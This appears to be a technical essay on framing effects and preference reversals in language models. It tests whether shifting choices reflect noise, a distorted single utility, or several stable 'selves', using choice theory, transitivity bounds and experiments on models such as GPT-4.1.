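# Framing Effects and Preference Reversals in Language Models as Evidence of Composite Agency

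## The shifts to be explained and three rival explanations

When a user asks a large language model to choose between two options, it usually names one, and researchers treat large sets of such choices as evidence of what the model prefers. The choices often change when someone rewords the question, reorders the options or places the question inside a different task. Some researchers take these changes as a sign that a model contains several stable sets of preferences and that different contexts bring out different ones. This hypothesis of composite agency competes with two simpler explanations.

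Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, asked six models to choose between a safe and a risky program in scenarios such as an outbreak that threatens 600 people. In the gain wording, the safe program saves 200 people for certain, while the risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. In the loss wording, 400 people die for certain under the safe program, while under the risky one there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, and otherwise all 600 die. The researchers wrote matching pairs about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and ran every version 30 times on each model. When given no further information, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 100 percent of runs with the gain wording and 38 percent with the loss wording. All six models chose the safe option less often with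 the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points.

Chandramouli and Gernand point out that the outbreak versions may not be exactly equivalent, because the first doesn't say what happens to the other 400 people. They also didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Ge and colleagues had found these models largely insensitive to gain and loss wording.

### Framing effects and preference reversals in people

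The outbreak question adapts a famous experiment on people. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the chooser prefers. In the standard theory of choice under risk, a gamble's utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Two descriptions of the same outcomes and probabilities must therefore receive the same number. A framing effect, which is a change in choice caused by describing the same options in different words, conflicts with that requirement.

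Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between a program with a certain outcome and a gamble to fight a disease that would probably kill 600 people. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 percent of 152 students chose the certain program. In a separate group of 155, 22 percent chose it when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

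Their explanation, prospect theory, keeps a single way of valuing outcomes but measures each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which the wording can move. The value of gains rises ever more slowly as they grow, and the same flattening holds for losses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of a gain is the square root of the number of lives and the value of a loss is minus that square root. Saving 200 for certain is then worth about 14.1, against 8.2 for a one-third chance of saving 600. Losing 400 for certain is worth −20, against about −16.3 for a two-thirds chance of losing 600. The certain program wins in the first comparison and the gamble wins in the second, with one value function throughout. (The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which push the same way here.)

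The human percentages are shares of people, while the GPT-4.1 percentages are shares of repeated runs of one model. A group of students can split 72 to 28 because its members hold different firm views. When one model's answers to the same prompt split, the cause may be only the random sampling of its words. The dispute is over whether anything inside the model corresponds to the students with differing views.

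A second human experiment kept the description of the options the same and changed the elicitation, the procedure used to draw out a preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 percent chance of losing 1 dollar, and the second gave a 33 percent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 percent chance of losing 2 dollars. The students first chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the bet more likely to win, 127 of the students put a higher price on the other bet. This is a preference reversal, in which a person ranks A above B under one elicitation and B above A under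 another.

Careless answers could produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested that explanation. They assumed that each student has one true preference within a pair, that a proportion p of these preferences favour the likely win, and that students misreport at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Solving the equations for their three experiments gave p(1 − p) as 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, all of which are impossible because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25 for any real proportion. At the nearest possible value, p = 0.5, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the error rates. In the first experiment, however, 42.5 percent of the responses combined choosing the likely win with pricing the long shot higher, and 3.1 percent did the opposite. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people process the bets differently in the two tasks, and that people setting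 a price start from the amount to win and adjust it downward too little. Their later study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the result in Las Vegas, with bets that lose money on average as well as bets that gain it.

### How researchers measure a model's preference

Most studies of language models use a forced choice, a question the model must answer by naming one of the listed options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) showed twelve models two investment portfolios labelled A and B, with the expected return and risk of each, and ended the prompt with "I choose Option". They counted the next token, the unit of text a model produces at each step, as the model's choice.

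Before it emits a token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If u(i) is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, a setting that the user can often control, then

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For two labels, the natural logarithm of the odds of A against B is simply (u(A) − u(B))/τ. A lead of one logit for A gives it about 73 percent of the probability shared by the two labels at temperature 1, about 88 percent at temperature 0.5 and 62 percent at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the highest-scoring token every time.

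Buchanan and Foster point out that this rule has the same form as a standard economic model, the random utility model. In that model, a chooser adds a random shock to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. The logits correspond to the utilities, and temperature sets the size of the shocks. The equivalence is exact for any single prompt, but it does not guarantee that an option keeps its score when the prompt changes.

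When a developer has released a model's weights, researchers can get the exact probability of each answer from the logits in one pass through the network. For most closed models, they must ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, which introduces sampling error. If the true split is even, the share measured over 30 runs has a standard error of about nine percentage points. With either method, a forced choice can hide reluctance to choose. In Buchanan and Foster's test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two labels.

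Labels and their positions also affect the probability of an answer, whichever portfolio they mark. To separate this effect from a preference between portfolios, Buchanan and Foster presented each menu twice, swapping the portfolios between A and B. Suppose that a model scores one portfolio 1 logit above the other and that label A always adds 3 logits. With the better portfolio under A, A leads by 4 logits. After the swap, A still leads by 2. A is the more probable answer both times, so the model appears to reverse its preference, though its valuation of the portfolios has not changed. Half the difference between the two leads, (4 − 2)/2, recovers the 1-logit preference. This works only if the label adds the same amount in both presentations. Chandramouli and Gernand instead randomised the position of the safe option on every run, which balances a position effect on average but does not measure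 it.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is a single ranking plus noise, meaning random variation in choices that is not evidence of a second ranking. Each option has a fixed score, every choice adds a fresh random error to each score, and the model picks the option with the higher total. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) write in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that earlier studies of model preferences generally make this assumption. On this account, rewording a question should change the answers no more than rerunning it does. GPT-4.1's gap between 100 percent and 38 percent, with 120 runs on each side, is far too large to be explained this way. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied high-stakes advice from seven models in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. Stating the same probability as a gain or as a loss changed the category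 of the recommendation in 32.4 percent of their groups of prompts. This effect was larger than the ordinary variation between repeated answers, though most of the changes involved uncertain answers and few were direct reversals. A looser version of the noise account lets every wording add its own error, with no consistent direction. It would not explain cases where a type of wording pushes choices the same way across many topics, as loss wording did in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, but it could still explain shifts that show no such direction.

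Another possibility is that the model has a single utility function, which the way a question is asked systematically distorts. Prospect theory's moving reference point is one such distortion, and the bonus for label A is another. An analyst who can invent a new distortion for each question can fit any set of answers. The account becomes testable once the analyst states the distortion in advance, or estimates it on some questions and uses it to predict the answers to others. If no single set of utilities, combined with a distortion of the stated form, predicts the new choices, that version of the account is false.

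Composite agency, the remaining explanation, attributes the choices to several selves. A self here is a stable ranking or utility function that holds across many questions and governs choice in some contexts or some samples. The word implies nothing about consciousness. The selves could produce choices through either of two arrangements:

- Under switching, one self decides each choice, and the context affects which one. The probability of choosing A is the sum, over the selves, of the chance that a self is in charge multiplied by the chance that this self picks A.
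- Under aggregation, several selves count in every choice. The utility of A might be a weighted sum of the utilities that the selves assign to it, with a single choice following from the total.

The share of safe answers to a single question is not enough to distinguish switching from aggregation. Suppose a model picks the safe option in 38 percent of runs at temperature 1. Under switching, a cautious self could decide those runs and a gambling self the rest. Under aggregation, a compromise that favours the gamble by about half a logit on every run could produce the same share.

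Nor do several selves produce a framing effect merely by being there. If none of them responds to wording, and the chance of each being in charge stays fixed, the model will give mixed answers, but in the same proportions under both wordings. Fixed weights under aggregation leave even less to see, because a fixed weighted sum of utility functions is itself one utility function. To explain GPT-4.1's shift, a composite account has to say that loss wording changes which self decides or how much each self counts. (Combining rankings by majority vote behaves differently and can yield cycles that no single ranking contains.)

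Published work does not always distinguish these arrangements. Chawla and colleagues describe a "parliament of thoughts" whose weighted aggregate produces each answer, but their statistical model draws one ranking for each comparison, which is switching rather than aggregation. They add that behaviour is only "as if" it came from these rankings, which do not imply a mechanism. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) fits a separate utility scale to each of several deployment contexts, the larger tasks in which a choice is set. Each scale could represent a self that its context evokes.

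One idea is that a self is a persona, a character with its own traits and values whose behaviour a language model produces. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters during initial training and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A change in behaviour does not by itself show a change of persona. Under the definition in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends has one persona throughout, because the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour.

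### What inconsistency leaves open

All three explanations allow a model to rank A above B on one occasion and B above A on another. Noise produces such reversals when two options score nearly the same. The bonus for label A produced one in the portfolio example without any randomness, and a change of self would also produce one. A single prompt cannot reveal a contradiction, because the logits always put the labels in some order. The evidence has to come from comparisons across prompts, and counting contradictions there shows only that no single, error-free ranking describes the choices.

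Composite agency also claims that the contradictions sort into a small number of rankings, each consistent across many questions. If loss wording brings forward a gambling self, researchers who have learned that self's ranking from the outbreak and storm problems should be able to predict its choices in new problems, including ones where its other preferences matter and gains and losses do not. If the model instead has a distortion in how it values losses, there is no reason to expect its other preferences to change as well.

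Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews show how easily using two methods of evaluation can be confused with containing two agents. When they confronted one student with his reversals, he defended them by saying that his methods for choosing and pricing were "two different models". They took such remarks as evidence that he evaluated bets differently in the two tasks. To conclude that he contained two agents, they would also need evidence that each method belonged to a wider set of preferences that stayed the same across problems.

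## What each explanation predicts about choices

Enough preference rankings can account for any set of inconsistent choices, so the composite agency explanation is untestable unless it limits the number of rankings or specifies when each one applies. Economists who study inconsistent choosers have worked out how strict those limits must be.

### How many rankings it takes to explain anything

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, considered a chooser who picks one option from every menu that can be drawn from n options. If the chooser has a single ranking, the option picked from a menu must also be picked from every smaller part of that menu that includes it. Real choosers often break this rule. Kalai and colleagues asked how many rankings an observer would need to explain the choices if a different ranking could apply to each menu,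 and proved that n − 1 are always enough.

The proof starts with an option b that the chooser does not pick when all n options are available. For each of the other n − 1 options, it uses a ranking with that option first and b second. If the chooser picks something other than b, the ranking headed by that pick explains the choice. If the chooser picks b, the menu must lack some option x, and the ranking with x first and b second selects b. We learn nothing about the chooser from these rankings, because the observer selects whichever one fits after seeing each choice.

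The problem is worse when questions offer only two options, as they do in most experiments on language models. If each pair gets one answer, two rankings can explain any set of answers, even random ones. Any ranking and its reverse are enough, because they order every pair in opposite ways, so each answer agrees with one of them.

A low count of rankings is stronger evidence against chance when the choices come from menus of all sizes. Kalai and colleagues also proved that the proportion of choice patterns that fewer than n − 1 rankings can explain tends to zero as the number of options, n, grows. By their formula, that proportion is below 0.2 percent for 20 options. If a model's choices from many menus of different sizes fit two rankings, chance is a poor explanation.

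A low count of rankings is more convincing when a simple rule determines which ranking applies. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a restaurant customer picks chicken from a menu of steak and chicken, but picks steak when frog's legs are also on offer. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The rule also makes sense, since a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a good steak.

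A high count, on the other hand, doesn't show that the chooser contains many of anything. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake uses only one ordering, by size. Yet Kalai and colleagues show that the number of rankings needed to describe this habit as switching is the base-2 logarithm of the number of slices, rounded up, so 16 slices require four. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) gives a sharper example, in which a ranking "owns" a menu if it decides the choice there. Suppose a chooser ranks five options, from best to worst, as x₁, x₂, x₃, d, e, but before choosing removes x₁ if e is on the menu, and both x₁ and x₂ if d is. The chooser picks x₁ from the first three options, x₂ once e is added, and x₃ once d is added too. All three picks were available every time, so no ranking can own two of these menus. An observer limited to switching must therefore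 report three owners, although the chooser has only one ranking and a veto.

Aggregation also needs a limit on the number of selves. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, found that when the way selves' utilities combine can depend on the menu, a researcher typically gets no testable predictions without such a limit, even if she knows exactly how the utilities combine. They measure a chooser's irrationality by how many times its choices break the single-ranking rule for menus. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), shows that, under one further assumption, at most five selves are generally needed for each such violation. Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019), in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, point out that fixed weights would remove this flexibility.

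### Choices recorded with their frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, built a theory for cases where the wording or layout of a question, rather than the analyst, determines which ranking applies. They describe each choice by a pair, where A is the set of options and f is the frame. A frame is anything observable that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. An important class of their models describes switching, in which each frame triggers its own ranking and the chooser takes the best available option by that ranking.

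The same class includes choosers who have only one utility function. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person values options by a utility u but adds a bonus to whichever option is the default. For each default, a single ranking describes the person's choices from every menu. The bonus a language model gives to the label A works the same way. An experimenter who finds consistent choices within each frame therefore cannot tell whether the chooser has several selves or one distorted utility.

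If the default option gets a bonus, changing the default moves only the old and new default options in the ranking, and the other options keep their order. Two selves with unrelated preferences would also disagree about the order of the other options.

Some choosers with a single set of preferences fail even the test of consistency inside a frame. For example, a person might have time to examine only two options, notice x before y and y before z, and like z best and x least. Offered all three, they look at x and y and pick y. Offered only y and z, they pick z. No single ranking explains both choices, even though the person's preferences and time limit stayed the same. The same could happen with a model that gave little weight to options late in a long list.

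The theory also shows that regular choices can look inconsistent when researchers don't record the frame. Suppose a chooser ranks x above y above z in a good mood and reverses the ranking in a bad one. An observer who knows the mood finds two simple rankings, but one who doesn't sees sometimes x and sometimes z chosen from the full menu, and never y. Yet y is sometimes chosen over x, and sometimes over z, when only those two are offered. No single preference relation produces that pattern, even one that leaves some pairs unranked. For a language model, the frame includes the exact wording, the order of the options and any surrounding task, and pooling data across these can hide a regular switch between rankings.

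Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating every change of circumstances as a frame. A matchmaker who recommends one man to one woman and a different man to another is not inconsistent, because the outcomes differ. Changing the task around a question may likewise change which answer is best.

### Voting cycles and the bound of 2

Several consistent rankings can produce circular choices. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that theory predicts circular preferences when people judge options by numerous criteria. The usual illustration comes from the theory of voting and goes back to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a model has three selves with the following rankings, best option first:

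- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Two of the three selves put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. If the model switches between selves at random and each decides a third of the time, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A in two-thirds of runs each. If the same selves instead take a majority vote on every question, the model makes each of those choices every time. The three rankings don't have to belong to agents. Someone who compares three apartments in pairs, and prefers whichever is better on two of price, size and location, can have preferences that form the same cycle.

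Switching with fixed weights has a limit that voting lacks. Write P(AB) for the rate at which the model picks A over B. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because agreeing with all three would place A above itself. Each answer comes from one ranking, so the three rates can never add up to more than 2:

P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CA) ≤ 2.

If a model draws one ranking at random from a fixed mixture for each choice, its rates of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to at most 2. Drawing equally from the three rankings in the voting cycle gives a total of exactly 2. Rates of 0.7 for all three choices add up to 2.1, so no fixed mixture can produce them, however many rankings it contains. A majority vote among the three rankings in the cycle gives a total of 3.

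*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* states the same limit as P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1. For up to five options, if the limit holds for every set of three, some mixture of rankings reproduces all the two-option rates. With six or more options, further conditions apply. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, researchers used this test on people, collecting 15 choices on each of the ten possible pairs of five items. As the title indicates, someone's choices can vary between occasions while every ranking behind them stays consistent.

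A total above 2 counts against a mixture only if the experimenter can rule out sampling error and position effects. Sampling error alone can lift a true total of 2 to 2.1. With true rates near 0.7, an experimenter needs roughly 250 independent answers per pair before an excess of 0.1 reaches two standard errors. Position effects are a more serious problem because more data won't remove them. For example, a model might be indifferent among A, B and C but pick the first-listed option 70 percent of the time. If the experimenter asks "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", each rate will be 0.7 and the total will be 2.1. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the results brings the rates back to 0.5.

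The bound also assumes that the selves have the same weights for all three questions. If the pair of options influences which self answers, each question can draw on a different mixture, and the total can reach 3. A violation therefore rules out a fixed mixture, but the model could still be switching between selves, with the options acting as a frame.

### Three forms of transitivity

A single ranking with independent noise makes a stricter prediction, called strong stochastic transitivity, if the errors all come from the same distribution. When A ranks above B and B above C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. This follows because the rate at which one option beats another depends only on the gap between their utilities and rises as the gap widens, and the gap from A to C is the sum of the other two. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) derives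 the rule in the same way, from the assumption that choice rates reflect only the options' positions on a one-dimensional scale.

Two weaker rules have the same form. When A beats B and B beats C at least half the time:

- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the two rates.
- Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time.

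Any choices that obey the strong rule also obey the moderate one, and any that obey the moderate rule also obey the weak one. Statisticians often prefer the strong rule because it makes estimation possible, but that is not evidence that choosers obey it. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that its assumptions allow accurate estimates of a whole table of choice rates, whereas the moderate and weak rules alone do not permit meaningful estimation.

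A chooser with one ranking can break the strong rule if some pairs are harder to compare than others. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, illustrate the idea with phone plans that combine a monthly fee with a price per gigabyte:

- Plan A costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte.
- Plan B costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte.
- Plan C costs $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte.

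For someone who uses four gigabytes a month, the bills are $24.80, $28.75 and $38.40, so A is best and C is worst. Most people will see at once that A beats B, because the fees are almost equal and A's data is a dollar cheaper per gigabyte. Comparing either plan with C is harder, because it means weighing the fee against the price of data, even though the bills differ by more.

In the moderate utility model, the rate of choosing one option over another rises with their difference in value divided by a distance that measures how dissimilar they are. Suppose the distances are 1.34 between A and B, 11.4 between B and C, and 12.4 between A and C. The savings of $3.95, $9.65 and $13.60, divided by these distances, are about 2.95, 0.85 and 1.10. Treated as log odds, these give choice rates of 0.95 for A over B, 0.70 for B over C and 0.75 for A over C. The strong rule would require at least 0.95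 for A over C, so the chooser breaks it by a wide margin while keeping one ranking and one set of values throughout.

The moderate rule still holds, since 0.75 exceeds 0.70, and it holds for every chooser of this kind. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) reports that He and Natenzon proved the converse. Apart from a detail about ties, any two-option choice rates that obey the moderate rule fit a moderate utility model. The distances in this model must behave like ordinary distances, so the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the distance through B. If difficulty can vary in any way, a single ranking guarantees only the weak rule.

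In the general sense economists use, a random utility model lets the options' utilities vary together from one choice to the next. Each draw of utilities ranks the options, so the model assigns a probability to each ranking and is equivalent to a mixture. Such a model can produce the voting cycle if, for example, the utilities of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1 on a third of occasions, 1, 3 and 2 on another third, and 2, 1 and 3 on the rest. Each option's utility then averages 2, and the choices form the cycle. Only the special case with independent, identically distributed errors around fixed utilities implies the strong rule. A study that finds a violation of the strong rule therefore rejects that special case, but not random utility in general. It also doesn't show that the rankings in a mixture are selves.

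Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), commenting on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* by Kalenscher and colleagues, treat the mixture of rankings and weak transitivity as two different ways of describing choices that vary but remain transitive. Neither implies the other, as the invented choice rates below show. The last column gives the sum P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CA).

| A over B, B over C, A over C | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Fixed mixture of rankings |
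|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.70, 0.75 | broken | holds | holds | possible (sum 1.90) |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 | broken | broken | holds | possible (sum 1.80) |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 (voting cycle) | broken | broken | broken | possible (sum 2) |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | broken | broken | holds | impossible (sum 2.20) |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.30 | broken | broken | broken | impossible (sum 2.10) |

The phone-plan rates in the first row also fit a mixture. A model that used the ranking A, B, C in 65 percent of runs, C, A, B in 20 percent, A, C, B in 10 percent and B, C, A in 5 percent would produce the same rates. If P(AC) is at least as large as the smaller of P(AB) and P(BC), then P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) is at most the larger of the two, which cannot exceed 1. Rates that satisfy the moderate rule therefore always stay within the bound of 2, and with five options or fewer, some mixture will reproduce them exactly.

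If a language model violates the strong rule, this is thus weak evidence about whether it has multiple selves. The violation rules out independent noise of a constant size, but either hard comparisons or a mixture could still explain it. If the model violates the weak rule and the total is no more than 2, this favours a mixture over any single ranking, provided that position effects are controlled. Even then, a single decision process could be responsible. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* applies the same three grades of transitivity to a roundworm's choices between odours, and traces the worm's irrational behaviour to effects within single sensory neurons.

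### Adding a third option

Questions with three or more options can distinguish explanations that make the same predictions about two-option questions. If a model's scores for two options stay fixed when a third is added, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities, the probabilities of the first two fall by the same proportion, so the odds between them don't change. This property is the probabilistic form of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

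If a model's answers come from a mixture of selves, adding a third option usually changes the odds between the first two. Suppose half of the answers come from a self that ranks A first, then D, then B, and half from a self that ranks D first, then B, then A. Between A and B, the model splits evenly. When D is added, A keeps its half and D takes all of B's, so the odds of A against B go from even to infinite. A single ranking with noise can have a similar effect if B and D are near-copies whose errors rise and fall together. Changed odds are therefore more direct evidence against independent noise than for multiple selves.

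Under a fixed mixture of rankings, adding an option to the menu can never raise an existing option's share. The new option can take first place from an existing one in some of the rankings, but it can't move an existing option into first place. The customer who switches to steak when frog's legs appear breaks this rule, since steak's share goes from zero to one. A composite account can explain that choice only if the menu changes which self decides. Shubatt and Yang show that a single set of values with hard comparisons can also raise an option's share when a clearly inferior decoy joins the menu.

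*Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) derives a related restriction for voting. It lets a chooser accept several options from a menu, or none, and asks when a panel of voters could account for those choices. If the panel's members and threshold stay the same, a chooser who accepts an option from a large menu must also accept it from every smaller menu that contains it. Choices can violate this condition, so voting can be tested in a way that unrestricted switching cannot. But the condition is the same whether an option needs one vote or a majority, so the accepted options alone could show that a voting account fits without showing which voting rule, if any, is in use.

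### A test with moving weights

None of these tests yet explains a framing effect. To produce one, the wording of a question has to change how much weight each self gets. If it changes only the weights, the shift in choices on one question limits the possible shifts on all the others.

Take two selves. On question i, the first picks the option of interest at the rate p₁(i) and the second at the rate p₂(i). Under frame f, the first self decides with probability w(f), so the model's choice rate is

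P(i, f) = w(f)·p₁(i) + (1 − w(f))·p₂(i).

Subtracting this from the same expression for a frame g gives

P(i, g) − P(i, f) = [w(g) − w(f)]·[p₁(i) − p₂(i)].

The first bracket is the change in weight, which is the same for every question. The second is the difference between the selves on a given question.

Suppose that on a question about a risky program, the first self picks the safe option 90 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. If the gain wording gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the model picks the safe option at a rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the loss wording reverses the weights, the rate falls to 0.34. This drop of 0.42 is the 0.6 fall in the first self's weight times the 0.7 difference between the selves' rates. On a second question, where the first self picks a given option at a rate of 0.5 and the second at 0.6, the same change in weight must raise the model's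 rate by 0.06, from 0.52 to 0.58.

A distortion can predict a different result on the second question. Suppose loss wording subtracts a constant from the log odds of the first-named option in both questions, and the constant is large enough to lower the first rate from 0.76 to 0.34. The second rate would then fall from 0.52 to about 0.15, whereas moving weights require it to rise slightly. If the distortion affects only how the model values gains and losses, and the second question involves neither, the second rate should stay at 0.52. Pure noise around one ranking predicts no systematic change on either question.

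The choice of second question affects how many runs an experimenter needs. Detecting a rise from 0.52 to 0.58 at two standard errors takes about 550 runs under each frame. A question on which the selves pick at rates of 0.1 and 0.9 would produce a rise of 0.48, which could be detected with 30 runs per frame. But the experimenter must already know something about the selves to find such a question.

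Researchers can run a version of the test without knowing how either self chooses, by adding a third frame that gives each self half the weight. The rate on the first question is 0.76, 0.55 and 0.34 across the three frames, and on the second it is 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58. Between any two frames, the first rate moves seven times as far as the second, in the opposite direction. The weights cancel out of that ratio, so if there are two fixed selves, it must be the same for every pair of frames. Two frames give only one ratio, with nothing to check it against. More selves allow more patterns, so in general an experimenter needs more frames than selves, along with enough questions, before the data can contradict the account.

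GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100 percent of the time under gain wording and 38 percent under loss wording. To explain this shift, the account requires a different self to take control in most runs. Any self with appreciable weight under gain wording must almost always choose the safe option. The gambles under loss wording must then come from a self that had almost no weight under gain wording but decides at least 62 percent of the answers under loss wording. If the loss wording gives that self control, its other preferences should appear just as often in unrelated questions with the same wording.

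Changing the weights affects choices differently under aggregation than under switching. Switching averages the selves' choice rates, whereas aggregation takes a weighted sum of their utilities and so averages their log odds. If two selves would pick an option at rates of 0.99 and 0.40, equal weights give a rate of 0.695 under switching and about 0.89 under aggregation. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.2, switching gives 0.55 and aggregation gives 0.60, which a small experiment could not tell apart.

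Weighted aggregation also overlaps with distortion. A weighted sum of two utilities equals the second utility plus w(f) times the difference between the first and the second. A single utility with a distortion whose strength depends on the frame has the same formula, so a good fit doesn't settle whether the added term comes from another self. Attributing the term to another self makes sense only if it combines with the original utility to form a second, stable set of preferences over many kinds of option.

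### Criteria for judging the evidence

These results suggest four things to look for in an experiment that claims to find several selves:

- **Few selves.** The number of rankings should be small compared with the number of menus and frames, and the rule that says when each one applies should be simple. A separate ranking for every frame restates the data.
- **Prediction of unseen choices.** Selves that researchers infer from some questions should predict the answers to others, and do so better than a single utility with hard comparisons or a stated distortion. Rosenfeld and colleagues judged their own models by this standard, because a model with enough score functions can reproduce any choices it has already seen. Rosenfeld and colleagues used records of flight, hotel and news choices, and later sections report similar comparisons for language models, including a fitted mixture of rankings.
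- **The same selves across frames and tasks.** A ranking that researchers find under one wording should reappear under others with a different weight, and its preferences on unrelated matters should come with it. Without this, the word "self" adds nothing to "the ranking in this frame".
- **Evidence independent of the choices.** Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves, because choices alone will typically not supply it. Kalai and colleagues likewise accept the economist Amartya Sen's point that judging whether choices are consistent requires something external to them. For a language model, one such source is the network's internal activity. If researchers could read from it which self was in charge before the model answered, and change the answer by changing that signal, they would have evidence that no count of choices can provide.

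## Experiments that change the wording of a choice

Chandramouli and Gernand trace the finding of framing effects in language models back to a 2023 study of GPT-3 by Binz and Schulz. That study and most later tests gave a model a short story and recorded its choice. Newer experiments vary more than the words for gains and losses, so they are more useful for distinguishing between the explanations.

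### Giving the model more information

In the runs described so far from Chandramouli and Gernand's study, the models read only the scenario. In other runs, each model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing. The cards covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who would be affected, with a line about each option. If wording matters because a model is uncertain about the options, reading the cards should weaken the effect of the wording.

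The gap in the table is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Every gap was smaller with two cards than with none. Part of that drop may come from the prompt, because models with cards had an extra step before choosing. The format was the same with two cards and with four, and the gap shrank further with four cards in four models but grew in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini.

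The cards also favoured the safe option. In the outbreak scenario, for example, the gamble would take effect two weeks late and have unknown side effects. Only the Benefits card listed an advantage of gambling. A model could therefore choose the safe option more often because of this added information and still be just as sensitive to wording.

Gemini 2.5 Flash may be such a case. Its gap fell from 27 points to 7, but Chandramouli and Gernand's regression estimated the same effect of loss wording with no cards and with four, −2.1 on the log-odds scale. A shift of that size lowers a choice rate of 95 percent to 70 percent, but a rate of 99 percent only to 92 percent. A single utility function with a constant distortion would produce this pattern if the cards made the safe option more attractive.

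GPT-4o-mini's gap grew because of its answers to the loss-worded scenarios. It chose the safe option there in 23 percent of runs with no cards, 60 percent with two, 38 percent with three and 34 percent with four. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test why. The Benefits card is one possible cause, since GPT-4o-mini opened it in 41 percent of runs at the two-card limit and 86 percent at the four-card limit. But GPT-4o's use of that card rose from 36 to 89 percent while its gap kept shrinking. GPT-4o-mini was also unusually sensitive to exact wording. With cards, its gap differed by 35 to 48 points between the original scenarios and two paraphrases that kept the same frame.

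The researchers gave the same cards to 198 students, who chose how many to open. When they opened one card or none, the students chose the safe option 69 percent of the time in the gain scenarios and 49 percent in the loss scenarios. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. This looks like the pattern in most of the models, but it is weak evidence that information reduces framing effects in people, because the students always saw the gain scenarios first, each topic appeared in only one wording, and the students opened fewer cards as the survey went on.

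In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from one scenario, the outbreak described in terms of deaths. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 66 of 90 runs there, and in at least 89 of 90 in each of the other loss-worded scenarios. If loss wording gives control to a bold self, we need to know why that self gambled more often on the outbreak than on the storm, the wildfire or the reserve fund. The cards may have persuaded it to choose the safe option in those three scenarios. Or the models may have reacted to the mention of deaths or recognised the textbook problem.

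### One utility function with a movable reference point

In prospect theory's general formula, gaining x has the value x^α and losing x has the value −λx^α. The earlier square-root illustration, which produced the framing effect without a second self, set α to 0.5 and λ to 1. When λ is above 1, a loss counts for more than an equal gain, which is called loss aversion.

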